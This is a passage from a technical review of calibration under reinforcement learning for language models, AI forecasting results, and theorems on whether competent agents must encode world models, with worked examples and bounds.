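Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that adding the two rewards together holds accuracy back. Let $R(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ is right and 0 otherwise, and let $\phi(y)$ be the confidence that goes with it. The proof assumes that the model is overconfident on average and that its right responses tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. It then compares the direction in which training would change the model to raise accuracy with the direction that would reduce the calibration loss $\ell$. The inner product of the two directions is

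$$-\ell'\,\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(R(y), \phi(y)\bigr),$$

where $\ell'$ is the rate at which the loss rises with average confidence. Both factors are positive under the assumptions, so the product is negative and the two directions partly oppose each other.

Suppose a model writes two kinds of response equally often. One has 95% confidence and is right 60% of the time, and the other has 75% confidence and is right 30% of the time. The model is overconfident, and it can lower its average confidence by writing more responses of the second kind. But those responses are wrong more often, so accuracy falls too.

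The remedy, called DCPO, separates the two kinds of training within each response. The model reasons and answers first, then writes its confidence. The correctness reward changes only the probabilities of the reasoning and answer tokens, and a separate reward changes only those of the confidence tokens. The confidence target combines whether this answer was right with the share of right answers among the eight that GRPO sampled for the question. That share is a much less noisy estimate of the model's chance of answering correctly than a single success or failure.

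Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning mode turned off, and averaged the results over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO, also asked for its confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

GRPO reached 60.4% accuracy when it did not have to state a confidence, 3.9 points above RLCR. When it did have to state one, its lead was only 0.9 points, so part of RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy comes from the longer answer format. Comparing DCPO with and without separate rewards is a fairer test of the theory, and separating the rewards improved both accuracy and calibration.

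The theorem behind the method assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, but the confidence reward uses the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target, which is not strictly proper. If the target were only whether the answer succeeded, a model with a 70% chance of success would be off by 0.42 on average when it stated 70% and by 0.30 when it stated 100%, so it would do best to claim certainty. Including the group's success rate in the target reduces this problem. In practice the flaw did less harm than one would expect, since a version trained only on individual successes and failures had an ECE of 0.138.

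### How a conflict can coexist with joint gains

The proof concerns the direction of a small step and does not limit where training can end. Even when the directions that improve success and calibration fastest partly oppose each other, another direction can improve both. This is impossible only when the two are exactly opposite.

The proof also assumes that each response has a fixed confidence, so the model can change its average confidence only by changing which responses it writes. A model that writes its confidence as a separate number can instead keep the better response and change "95%" to "60%", which removes the overconfidence without reducing accuracy. RLCR and DCPO both allow this, and the optimum that Damani and colleagues describe combines the most accurate answer with calibrated confidence.

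The calibration gap need not grow as accuracy improves, even if the confidence of each response is fixed. The derivation of how to reduce the calibration loss treats the model's accuracy as constant. In the example with two kinds of response, moving entirely from the worse kind to the better one raises accuracy by 30 points and confidence by 20, so the gap between them shrinks from 45 points to 35.

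Success and calibration unavoidably conflict when the model's confidence is just its probability of answering A. If A is correct 60% of the time, success requires that probability to be 100%, while calibration requires it to be 60%. The earlier argument that acting and predicting must conflict applies in this same case, where one distribution has to serve both purposes. Overconfidence in stated percentages, by contrast, comes from the reward and is not a necessary result of greater competence.

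### Why discrimination can fall

RLCR and DCPO both rely on a confidence that the model writes out. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, instead used the probability the model gives to its own response, measured as the average log-probability per token. They calculated a form of AUROC, which here is how often a right response scores higher than a wrong response to the same question. During GRPO training on mathematics, this AUROC fell steadily while accuracy rose.

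Wang and colleagues trace the fall in AUROC to GRPO's advantages, which are the same for every right response to a question, however likely the model found it. They show that this makes GRPO's update equivalent to widening the average gap in score between right and wrong responses. AUROC instead depends on in how many pairs the right response scores higher than the wrong one. If three pairs have gaps of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, the right response scores higher in two of them. Training could change the gaps to 3.0, −0.2 and −0.3, which raises the average but leaves the right response ahead in only one pair.

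The result shows that GRPO is not guaranteed to improve discrimination, but not that it must make discrimination worse. The paper's statement that reward-only advantages "inevitably" misalign training with calibration is therefore too strong. Li, Du and colleagues found that a GRPO-trained model's confidence after reasoning was good enough to improve a vote among its sampled solutions. They started from an instruct model and measured confidence differently, which may explain the disagreement.

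The alternative, CAPO, replaces the linear objective with a logistic one, $\log(1+e^{-t/\tau})$, where $t$ is the gap between a right and a wrong response, so pairs that already have a wide gap add little. With the 7B model's setting ($\tau = 0.5$), a wrongly ordered pair with $t = -0.5$ has 2.7 times the influence of a correctly ordered pair with $t = 0.5$. CAPO also uses the base model's calibration to filter the training data. It ignores right responses to which the base model assigns very low probability, which are probably lucky guesses, and wrong responses to which it assigns very high probability, which may contain only a small error.

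On the AIME 2025 competition problems, the 7B model had an AUROC of 0.79 after CAPO and 0.54 after GRPO, and the 1.5B model had 0.78 and 0.63. Accuracy after CAPO was about the same or better. When the researchers used confidence to choose among sampled answers to two years of AIME problems, the 7B model's accuracy was 38.3% with CAPO and 33.3% with GRPO. The difference is about three problems out of 60, so the AUROC figures are stronger evidence.

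CAPO corrects only how the scores rank solutions. Wang and colleagues do not try to make the scores readable as probabilities of being correct, because a solution's average log-probability is not directly comparable to its chance of being right.

### Forecasting, where the probability is the answer

A model can't look up the answer to a question such as whether a company will file for a stock-market listing before March, so it has to give a probability. Under a proper scoring rule, training for success and training for calibration are then the same thing.

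*Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (Thinking Machines, 2026) describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The model received a summary of relevant research and estimated when an event would happen. Its reward was the Brier score of the resulting probability, on about 10,000 questions whose outcomes were known to Mantic but came after the model's training data. On new questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, its score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The final score was slightly above those of the best general models in the comparison. The gain is equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the true outcome from 65% to 69%.

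That score combines calibration with discrimination, so it can't show how much each improved. *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel et al., 2025) reports calibration directly and found that reinforcement learning on prediction-market questions greatly improved it in a 14B model. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) combines accuracy with a version of the Brier score for open-ended questions to train an 8B forecasting model. The developers' post *OpenForecaster* reports that the better calibration carried over to science and factual questions unrelated to forecasting.

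AI systems now compete with the best human forecasters. They took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. In a separate contest over the summer, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935), according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. The professionals still did better individually, with four of them ahead of every bot.

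These results provide little evidence about how reward training affects a single model's probabilities. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that the leading systems are usually specialised, with forecasting software built around the model. Mantic performed strongly in the Metaculus Cup of autumn 2025 before it had fine-tuned any model.

Combining forecasts also helps. If one run gives 90% and another 50%, their average of 70% has a Brier score 0.04 lower than the average of the two runs' scores, whether or not the event happens. The improvement equals the variance of the forecasts, so it disappears if every run gives the same forecast. In the spring 2026 contest, Metaculus found that the best bot alone finished 4.51 points behind the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots finished about 2 points behind. Adding weaker bots eventually made the team worse, and Wilson's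 team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points.

The clearest data on calibration come from adjusting forecasts after they are made. Platt scaling changes a forecast's log-odds $z$ to $a + bz$, with $a$ and $b$ fitted to past results. This is temperature scaling with an added shift, and for positive $b$ it keeps the forecasts in the same order, so any improvement comes from calibration. In Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), Platt scaling improved the Brier score of bots from two earlier tournaments by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. That is a useful amount, given that only 0.020 separated the best model listed on ForecastBench, another forecasting benchmark, from expert human forecasters in October 2025.

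Such an adjustment can change which forecaster wins a comparison. The same Metaculus review describes a system whose Brier score improved from 0.0999 to 0.0934 after Platt scaling, which moved it ahead of a human crowd that scored 0.0952. Nobody had applied the adjustment to the crowd's forecasts, and the system's results did not hold up on other questions.

How much these techniques contributed to the current results is less clear. In autumn 2025, 86% of the winning bots combined several forecasts. But Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, a survey of the spring 2026 contest, found no significant link between a bot's score and either combining forecasts or capping extreme ones. The survey covered about 41 bots that all differed in other ways, so it could easily have missed a real benefit.

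### Which probabilities each method repairs

| Method | What improves | What it does not train |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR and DCPO | The percentage written after an answer | The spread of sampled answers |
| CAPO | The order of response probabilities within a question | Their level as percentages |
| Forecasting with a Brier reward | The stated probability of an event | The spread of sampled answers to ordinary questions |
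| Averaging and Platt scaling | The final forecast | The model |

The most successful of these methods have the model report its uncertainty separately from its answer, so its choice of answer can become as predictable as maximizing the reward requires. None of the methods is designed to restore the base model's calibrated next-token probabilities.

Forecasting events well is also different from knowing what actions cause. Alexander lists conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash, among the open problems. An agent's choices depend on conditional forecasts of what would happen if it took each action.

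## How can an agent with no randomness in its choices contain a model of probabilities?

An agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation has zero output entropy, but its choices can still depend on accurate probabilities. An observer can recover those probabilities by changing the task and watching when the choice changes.

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives a medical example. A hidden condition decides which of two treatments works, and an experimenter controls how common the condition is. Suppose treatment 1 cures 80% of patients with the condition, treatment 2 cures 40% of those without it, and neither helps anyone else. An agent that knows how common the condition is and always picks the better treatment will switch from treatment 2 to treatment 1 when a third of patients have the condition, because each treatment would then cure about 27% of all patients. The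 agent's choices involve no randomness, but the experimenter can infer from the switching point that treatment 1 cures patients with the condition twice as often as treatment 2 cures those without it.

Levine uses the example to explain an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that adapt to changes in their environment. In the 2025 theorem of Richens, Abel and colleagues, the environment stays the same and the goals change.

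### The agents and goals in the theorem

Richens and colleagues consider a world with finitely many states and at least two actions. The current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each next state, and these probabilities stay fixed. The agent can see which state it is in and can reach any state from any other. The agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns one action. The proof assumes that this policy is deterministic, so the theorem applies to agents whose choices have zero entropy.

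The simplest goals are to reach some state now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these, and an either-or goal lets the agent choose between sequences. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, through a fixed series of steps, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The better option depends on how likely the repair is to work and how easy engineers are to find. The depth $d$ of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

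The failure rate $\delta$ compares the agent with the best possible policy. For every goal up to depth $d$, the agent must satisfy

$$P(\text{success}) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\text{success under } \pi).$$

If the best policy would reach a goal half the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.2$ must reach it at least 40% of the time. The theorem requires nothing else of the agent. It may have any architecture and any training, and its preferences need not obey the axioms of rational choice.

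Now let $p$ be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy fully determines an estimate $\hat p$ whose error is at most

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(d-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The same holds for every transition in the world. The error bound shrinks as the agent fails less often or achieves longer goals. For an agent nearly perfect at long goals, it shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to $1/d$.

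An agent that is optimal only at single-step goals need not contain a model of probabilities. Its choices would also be optimal in a world where all actions had the same effects, whatever the probabilities of those effects, so the choices cannot reveal the probabilities. Only goals with several steps make the agent's policy depend on how large the probabilities are.

### Reading a probability from a switch

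Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens on 35% of pushes and then swings shut. In the proof, the robot chooses between two bets on the next $n$ pushes. If it first presses a red button, it achieves the goal when the door opens at most $k$ times. If it first presses a blue button, it achieves the goal when the door opens more than $k$ times. It then only has to keep returning to the door and pushing. Since it cannot affect how many pushes succeed, its choice of button determines its chance of achieving the goal.

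Each push counts as two sub-goals (get to the door and push it, then see the required result), and the button adds one more. With $n$ pushes the depth is therefore $d = 2n+1$, or 41 for 20 pushes. The number of openings $X$ follows the binomial distribution,

$$P(X=r) = \binom{n}{r}\,p^r(1-p)^{n-r},$$

and adding up these terms gives the chance of winning each bet. For $p = 0.35$ and $n = 20$, the chances near the middle of the range are:

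| $k$ | Red wins (at most $k$) | Blue wins (more than $k$) | Better bet | Failure rate if the robot picks the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12% | 88% | Blue | 0.87 |
| 5 | 25% | 75% | Blue | 0.67 |
| 6 | 42% | 58% | Blue | 0.29 |
| 7 | 60% | 40% | Red | 0.34 |
| 8 | 76% | 24% | Red | 0.69 |
| 9 | 88% | 12% | Red | 0.86 |

An optimal robot presses blue for every $k$ up to 6 and red from 7 onwards. If the door opened on half of all pushes, the robot would switch at 10 instead.

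The extraction algorithm increases $k$ one step at a time and records the first value $k^*$ at which the robot presses red. It then estimates the probability as

$$\hat p = \frac{k^* - \tfrac12}{n} = \frac{6.5}{20} = 0.325.$$

The error is 0.025, about a quarter of the theorem's bound of 0.107 for a perfect agent at this depth. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition function.

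Even a perfect robot's switching point gives the probability only to a limited precision, because the robot would switch at 7 for any probability between about 0.328 and 0.377. The formula's estimate of 0.325 is slightly below this range, so a better estimate is possible, but it is within the bound, which is all the theorem requires. Using more pushes locates the switching point more precisely.

### Agents that make mistakes

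An imperfect robot may sometimes pick the worse bet, and the last column of the table gives the failure rate that each such mistake would cause. A robot with a failure rate of at most 0.2 cannot make any of these mistakes, so it still switches at exactly $k=7$. If the limit is 0.5, the robot could get $k=6$ or $k=7$ wrong, so it would first press red at 6, 7 or 8, which gives estimates between 0.275 and 0.375. Even if the limit is 0.9, the first red press must come between 4 and 10, which gives estimates between 0.175 and 0.475.

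The general bound follows from the same reasoning. The robot chose red at $k^*$ and blue one step earlier, so neither choice can have been too bad. After some rearranging, this means that

$$P(X \le k^*) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta} \quad\text{and}\quad P(X \ge k^*) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}.$$

For a perfect agent, both chances are at least one half, so $k^*$ is the median number of openings. For an imperfect agent, $k^*$ may be some distance from the middle of the distribution. Richens and colleagues limit that distance with Chebyshev's inequality. Under this inequality, a random quantity is at least $t$ standard deviations above its mean with probability at most $1/(1+t^2)$, and the same limit applies below the mean. If $k^*$ is $t$ standard deviations from the mean, then $t^2 \le 1/(1-\delta)$. The standard deviation of $X$ is $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$, and dividing the maximum distance by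 the number of pushes gives the theorem's bound.

An agent can therefore fail at most of its goals and still have to get the probability right. For the door, the bound falls to 0.05 after 91 pushes if the robot is perfect, and after 910 pushes if it achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate. Over a long series, the share of pushes that open the door is almost always close to 35%. A robot that bet on a very different share would almost never win, so it would achieve less than a tenth of the best possible success rate.

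Expecting one failure rate to hold for all goals is unrealistic. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if a deterministic agent is not optimal and chooses by its current state and goal alone, its failure rate cannot stay below any fixed level short of 1 as goals get longer. Small disadvantages multiply, so an agent with 99% of the best achievable chance of success at each sub-goal has 66% of the best achievable chance over 41 sub-goals and less than 2% over 400. However, the proof by Richens and colleagues uses only about $n$ goals for each transition, and the robot faces just one real decision in those goals, so an agent can do very badly at most long goals and still reveal this transition's probability.

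Lu and colleagues develop this into a separate guarantee for each transition, using bets between exactly $k$ and exactly $k+1$ openings. For the door, the robot again switches at 7, their formula gives an estimate of 0.357, and the bound for a perfect agent is 0.024 instead of 0.107. This advantage depends on the agent being very good. With a failure rate of 0.2, their bound is 0.116, almost the same as the original theorem's 0.119. Certifying that the agent is competent at these bets also requires the true probability, or a good measurement of it. The procedure is therefore more useful for auditing an agent in a simulator, where the probabilities are available, than for learning about the world from the agent.

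### Experiments with imperfect agents

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction on agents that violated the theorem's assumptions. They generated a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most 5 possible outcomes. Agents learned about this world from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each number of steps.

The tests used a simpler algorithm, in which the robot chooses between a bet on a run of successes and a bet on a run of failures. For the door, the chance of 20 failed pushes in a row is 0.65 to the power of 20, or about 0.00018. Eight openings in a row are slightly more likely than that and nine are less likely, so a perfect robot would bet on eight openings over 20 failures, but not on nine. Solving for the probability gives an estimate of 0.356. The robot would almost never win either bet, but it only has to choose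 the more likely one for the method to work.

For every amount of experience and every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The extraction still worked with goals of depth 50, where the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. Increasing the depth to 600 reduced these errors only slightly, to 0.155 and 0.031. The remaining error probably came from the agents' own mistaken ideas of the world, which longer goals let the extraction recover more precisely but cannot correct.

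These agents planned with an explicit model of the world, but the algorithm used only their choices. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from imperfect agents that have one. It does not test whether agents trained without an explicit model acquire one.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) studies this problem using Q-values, an agent's estimates of the future reward from each action. It gives conditions under which the Q-values for a set of goals fit only one set of transition probabilities. In its experiments, agents trained on a handful of goals often encoded those probabilities very precisely. A Q-value is a graded number, so it can carry much more information than a choice between red and blue.

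### Agents that choose at random

A language model normally samples its outputs, so a theorem about deterministic agents does not directly cover it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random, if the failure rate is below one half.

The limit is one half because a robot that flips a fair coin between red and blue wins exactly half the time, whatever $k$ is. No robot can win more than 100% of the time, so the coin-flipper's failure rate never exceeds 0.5, even though its choices contain no information about the door. A robot with a failure rate below 0.5 must favour the better bet whenever one bet is much better than the other. Cifuentes finds the last $k$ at which blue is at least as probable as red and divides it by the number of pushes.

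Randomness makes this switching point less precise. Cifuentes considers the case of $p=0.35$, $n=20$ and a failure rate of 0.2. The last blue choice should come at 6, but it could also come at 5 or 7. To keep its failure rate within 0.2, a robot that randomises needs to choose the better bet only 30% of the time at $k=6$ and 40% at $k=7$. It can therefore favour the worse bet in both cases, whereas a deterministic robot with the same failure rate can never choose it. Randomising roughly doubles the guaranteed error, from 0.12 to 0.23.

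Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, calculates how much probability an agent can place on the worse bet. Let $w$ be that probability, and let $m$ be the margin, meaning how far the better bet's chance of winning is above 50%. If the agent then plays its chosen bet as well as possible, its failure rate on that goal, which Nayebi calls normalised regret, is

$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

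At $k=4$ the better bet wins 88% of the time, so a regret of 0.05 allows the robot to put at most 6% of its probability on the worse bet. At $k=6$ the better bet wins only 58% of the time, and the same regret allows up to 17%. When the two bets are equally good, regret does not restrict the choice at all. The more a wrong choice would reduce the agent's chance of winning, the less often low regret allows it.

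Nayebi's estimator uses the choices at every threshold. It adds up the probabilities of pressing blue, subtracts one half and divides by the number of pushes:

$$\hat p = \frac1n\left(\sum_{k=0}^{n} P(\text{blue at } k) - \frac12\right).$$

A perfect deterministic robot presses blue with certainty at the seven thresholds from 0 to 6, so its probabilities of pressing blue sum to 7 and the estimate is again 0.325. A second robot presses blue at each threshold with exactly the probability that blue will win, for example 58% at $k=6$ and 40% at $k=7$. These probabilities add up to the expected number of openings, which is also 7, so the estimate is the same even though the first robot's choices have no entropy and the second's randomness matches the uncertainty of the world.

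Using all the thresholds also makes the estimate less sensitive to a single mistake. Suppose the deterministic robot wrongly presses red at $k=1$ but chooses correctly everywhere else. The original algorithm stops at the first red choice and returns 0.025. Nayebi's estimator loses one term of its sum and returns 0.275.

This tolerance lets Nayebi replace the worst-case failure rate with an average one. If the average regret over all transitions and thresholds is $\bar\delta$, one version of the bound on the average error is $1.73/\sqrt n + 1.5\,\bar\delta$, plus a term that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. For long goals, the average error is at most about one and a half times the average regret. For short goals, the bound guarantees almost nothing, since its first term alone is 0.39 with 20 pushes. The worked example shows that an estimate can be far more accurate than the bound guarantees.

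### What one confident answer can show

A robot that wrongly treats the door as opening half the time would switch at 10 instead of 7. It would still choose correctly at 18 of the 21 thresholds, going wrong only at 7, 8 and 9, and its average regret would be 9%. At $k=2$ it would press blue every time, as a robot with the right probability does. The two robots differ only in how their choices vary across goals.

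Nayebi proves a general result of this kind for worlds that the agent can only partly observe. If an agent can only bet for or against an event, its bets reveal which side is more likely but not how much more likely. Nayebi constructs two worlds with different probabilities but the same best bet on every question. Likewise, in the A-or-B questions described earlier, the trained model answers A whether A has a 60% or 90% chance of being correct.

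Another set of choices can separate these cases. Suppose the agent can either bet on A or take a lottery ticket that wins 75% of the time. It should bet on A if A has a 90% chance and take the ticket if A has a 60% chance. Nayebi proves that a series of such offers recovers A's probability. With ten tickets whose chances of winning run from 5% to 95% in steps of ten points, a perfect agent prefers A to six of them in the 60% case and to nine of them in the 90% case. The share of tickets it turns down estimates A's probability with a typical error of at most 0.05. For an agent with an average regret of 0.02 on these offers, the bound on the typical error rises to 0.21.

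An agent that gives an overconfident answer to one question may therefore have an accurate model of the probabilities, or it may always choose A without representing any probability. The theorem gives no reason to expect an agent's token probabilities to match observed frequencies, since a deterministic policy gives every choice a probability of zero or one. To find out whether an agent no longer represents a probability, a researcher has to give it goals for which that probability changes the best choice, and then check whether it chooses well.

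### Goals that refer to things the agent cannot see

Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that cannot see the full state of the world. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which seems too strong but is explained by the goals. After pressing red or blue, the robot can wander at random and will eventually push the door often enough without knowing where it is. It can also achieve a goal without ever observing that it has done so, because the goals refer to what really happens. But it must still choose the better bet at the start, which requires the right probability.

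Cifuentes notes that the result can fail if goals refer only to what the agent observes. In a world where all states look alike, an agent could then be optimal without any information about the transitions. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, instead assume that the world can return to a starting point. The agent can then meet the same history repeatedly, and its choices reveal a model of what it will observe. Approximate resets are enough, and add only a small, bounded error.

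### Does the agent use the model?

Even if an observer can work out a probability from an agent's choices, the agent may not compute with that probability. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. Levine goes further, pointing out that the earlier theorem on changing environments leaves open whether the agent represents the recovered model internally at all. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), both theorems treat the agent as a mapping from tasks to policies and recover the world model by querying that mapping with different inputs.

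A robot could choose its bets from a lookup table with 21 entries, one for each value of $k$, of which the first seven are "blue" and the rest "red". The algorithm would recover 0.325 from this robot as easily as from one that stores the door's probability and calculates each bet. But only the robot with the stored probability could use what it stores for another goal, such as working out whether the door or a window is the better choice.

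The table does contain information about the door, though, and that information cannot have come from the extraction algorithm, which receives no data about the world and works the same way for every agent and environment that meets the assumptions. Its output is therefore cleaner evidence than that of a trained probe, which may have learned part of the answer from its training data.

The theorem by Richens and colleagues differs from older results that attribute models to agents because it requires the agent to be competent. In 1954, Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it maximised expected utility under some set of beliefs. Richens and colleagues object that it may be possible to fit such beliefs even to a purely random policy, so they need not be related to the world. In their theorem, the agent's competence ties the recovered model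 to the real probabilities. Lu and colleagues show that if an agent fails at a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour looks successful.

Richens and colleagues go further and conclude that a capable network's activations must encode the world model, because the policy is a function of those activations. But when the network handles one goal, its activations need only enough information to choose red or blue. The information about the door's probability may be spread over the responses to many goals, so a probe that reads the activations for one goal might not find it. The weights must contain this information in some form, since they produce all the responses, but the theorem doesn't specify which form.

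Nayebi's result on memory bears more directly on the agent's internal state. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but an event has a 90% chance after one and a 10% chance after the other. If the agent's memory is the same after both, it must bet the same way, and its average regret over the two is at least 0.44. An agent with low regret must therefore remember something that distinguishes the histories, although its memory need only be detailed enough to support the bets on which it is tested.

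The number of possible goals is another reason to expect the agent to contain more than a table of answers. According to Cifuentes, this number grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no physical system could store a separate answer for each goal. An agent that is good at a very wide range of long goals has to compute its answers from something more compact, and the transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. This storage argument is not part of the proof, which needs only a small set of goals whose answers would easily fit in a table.

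Experiments could test whether an agent computes its choices from a stored probability or reads them from a lookup table. Changing a stored probability inside the network should move the agent's switching points on many related goals at once, while changing one table entry would affect only one goal.

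## Which knowledge must a competent language-model agent have, and which may it lose?

To apply these theorems to a language model, we have to decide what counts as its world. The world could be the text itself or whatever the text acts on, such as a computer, a game or a person. The theorems' guarantees depend almost entirely on this choice.

### If the world is the text

*From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The transition appends the token to the text. If the text is "The food was" and the model picks "bland", the next state is "The food was bland" with probability 1. Everything the model has learned about language is in its policy.

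The theorem of Richens and colleagues is about transition probabilities, which on this reading are all 0 or 1. It guarantees only that a competent agent has learned that writing "bland" adds "bland" to the text. The agent need not have learned how often people write "bland" after "The food was", so a model could lose all its ability to predict human text without contradicting the theorem.

The theorem also assumes finitely many states, each reachable from every other. That assumption fails here because text only gets longer, so there are infinitely many states and the model can never return to an earlier one. The extraction procedure, which repeatedly sends the robot back to the same door, could not work. If the model instead sees only the last 1,000 tokens, the number of states is finite, and the model can reach any of them by writing it out in full. The assumptions then hold, but the guarantee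 is as trivial as before.

### If the world is a computer, a game or a person

For an agent that operates a computer, the state is everything on the machine, an action is a command, and the transition is what the command does. In this setting, the theorem implies that an agent that is good at enough long goals must know how likely an installation is to fail or a test is to pass.

If the environment is a person, the transition probabilities describe how people respond to what the agent writes. World modelling and text prediction overlap here because the responses are human text. A customer-service agent has to anticipate customers' replies when they affect its goals, but it does not need to know how strangers write restaurant reviews. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) gives an example of this skill, in which a model trained on next-state prediction considered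 a range of plausible user replies before predicting one.

These environments fit the theorem's assumptions to different degrees:

| Assumption | Text so far | Computer | Chess against a fixed program | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finitely many states | Only with a limited window | Yes, but an enormous number | Yes | Not in any useful sense |
| Every state reachable from every other | Only with a limited window | Only if someone can reset it | Only by starting a new game | No, people remember |
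| Fixed transition probabilities | Yes | Until the software changes | Yes | No, people learn |
| Agent sees the whole state | Yes | No | Yes | No |

A sandboxed computer, which developers can restore to an earlier state, fits fairly well, but a live website fits less well because nobody can undo actions such as sending an email. Even in a sandbox, the agent sees only part of the state. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *ECHO* that a terminal's output does not show the full file system or all the running processes.

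Time limits are another difference. In the hidden-state version of the theorem, the agent can wander at random until it reaches the right place. Cifuentes warns that the result might not hold if slow agents were penalised. Shrivastava and colleagues gave their training agents at most 16 turns per task, too few to try one command 20 times. Language-model agents therefore rarely face the exact goals used in the proofs, so the theorems are more a guide to what these agents must know than a guarantee.

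### One-shot answers need only a ranking

The theorem guarantees nothing about myopic agents, which pursue only the immediate outcome of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that no such guarantee is possible: they construct a single policy that is optimal for every value of the transition probability between 0 and 1.

A myopic agent may still need to rank its options, for example to choose the repair that is more likely to work. But it would make the same choice whether two repairs had 20% and 10% chances of working or 95% and 90%, so it never needs to know the probabilities.

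RLVR on single questions has this form if we treat the whole answer as one action and the result of the check as its outcome. The theorem therefore doesn't require a perfect exam-taker to know how likely its best answer is to be right.

When an agent can do something other than answer, its best action can depend on how likely its answer is to be right. Suppose it can submit its work now or check it first. Checking corrects any mistake but uses up the remaining time in 20% of cases, so it succeeds 80% of the time. The agent should submit at once if its work has a 90% chance of being right and check if the chance is 60%. The chance that its answer is correct is then a transition probability, the probability that the tests pass if it submits. Long agent tasks could therefore reward a model for keeping an estimate of its own reliability, which single questions do not. The estimate would have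 to show in the model's choices, but not necessarily in its token probabilities.

Deterministic behaviour alone is not evidence that an agent knows its environment, since an agent that takes the same action in every state is deterministic and may know nothing. The good regulator theorem, an influential result from 1970, is supposed to show that whatever controls a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, an agent that minimises the entropy of its environment must act deterministically.

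### Rare events and untested distinctions

A competent agent may not know the probabilities of rare events. Suppose a command wipes the disk once in 1,000 uses. For a perfect agent on goals of depth 41, the theorem allows an error of about 0.7 percentage points, seven times that probability, so the agent could treat the command as completely safe. The permitted error falls below one in 1,000 only when goals reach a depth of about 2,000.

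The bets from the proof show why. An event with less than a 3.4% chance on each try will probably not happen at all in 20 tries, so the best bet is "at most $k$ times" for every $k$ from 0 up. A perfect agent therefore makes the same 21 choices whether the chance is zero, 0.1% or 3%. But at 0.1% per use, the chance of at least one wiped disk over 1,000 uses is 63%, so an agent that succeeds at goals that long has to take the risk into account.

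More generally, Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must keep a distinction its goals never depend on. In the small networks of Li, Zheng and colleagues, letter case never affected the reward, so the theorems would not have required those networks to retain information about it.

No goal about what happens can require an agent to know certain distinctions between worlds. Suppose a door opens on half of all pushes and half of all pulls. In one world, a hidden latch, reset at random before each attempt, makes either both actions work or neither. In another, the latch makes exactly one work. The agent can try only one action per attempt, so the transition probabilities are the same in both worlds. Nayebi proves that even perfect knowledge of transition probabilities does not, in general, determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

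The tested distinctions can also be coarse. An agent that faces only even-odds bets can treat events with chances of 60% and 90% as the same without betting any worse. Its memory would then lose the information that calibration needs.

### What an agent has to remember

An agent that cannot see the full state has to rely on its memory of earlier events. Nayebi's result on memory showed that an agent that confuses two histories that require opposite bets must sometimes bet wrongly. How much this hurts performance depends on how often the confusion matters.

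Let $q$ be how often the agent confuses two such histories, and let $m$ be how far the chances are from 50% in each. The average regret is then at least

$$q \cdot \frac{2m}{1+2m}.$$

In the earlier example, with chances of 90% and 10%, $m$ was 0.4 and every test depended on the distinction, so the minimum was 0.44. If only one test in 20 depended on it, the minimum would be 0.022, and an agent with an average regret of 0.03 could have lost the distinction completely. Low average regret is therefore much stronger evidence that an agent has kept knowledge it needs often than knowledge it needs occasionally.

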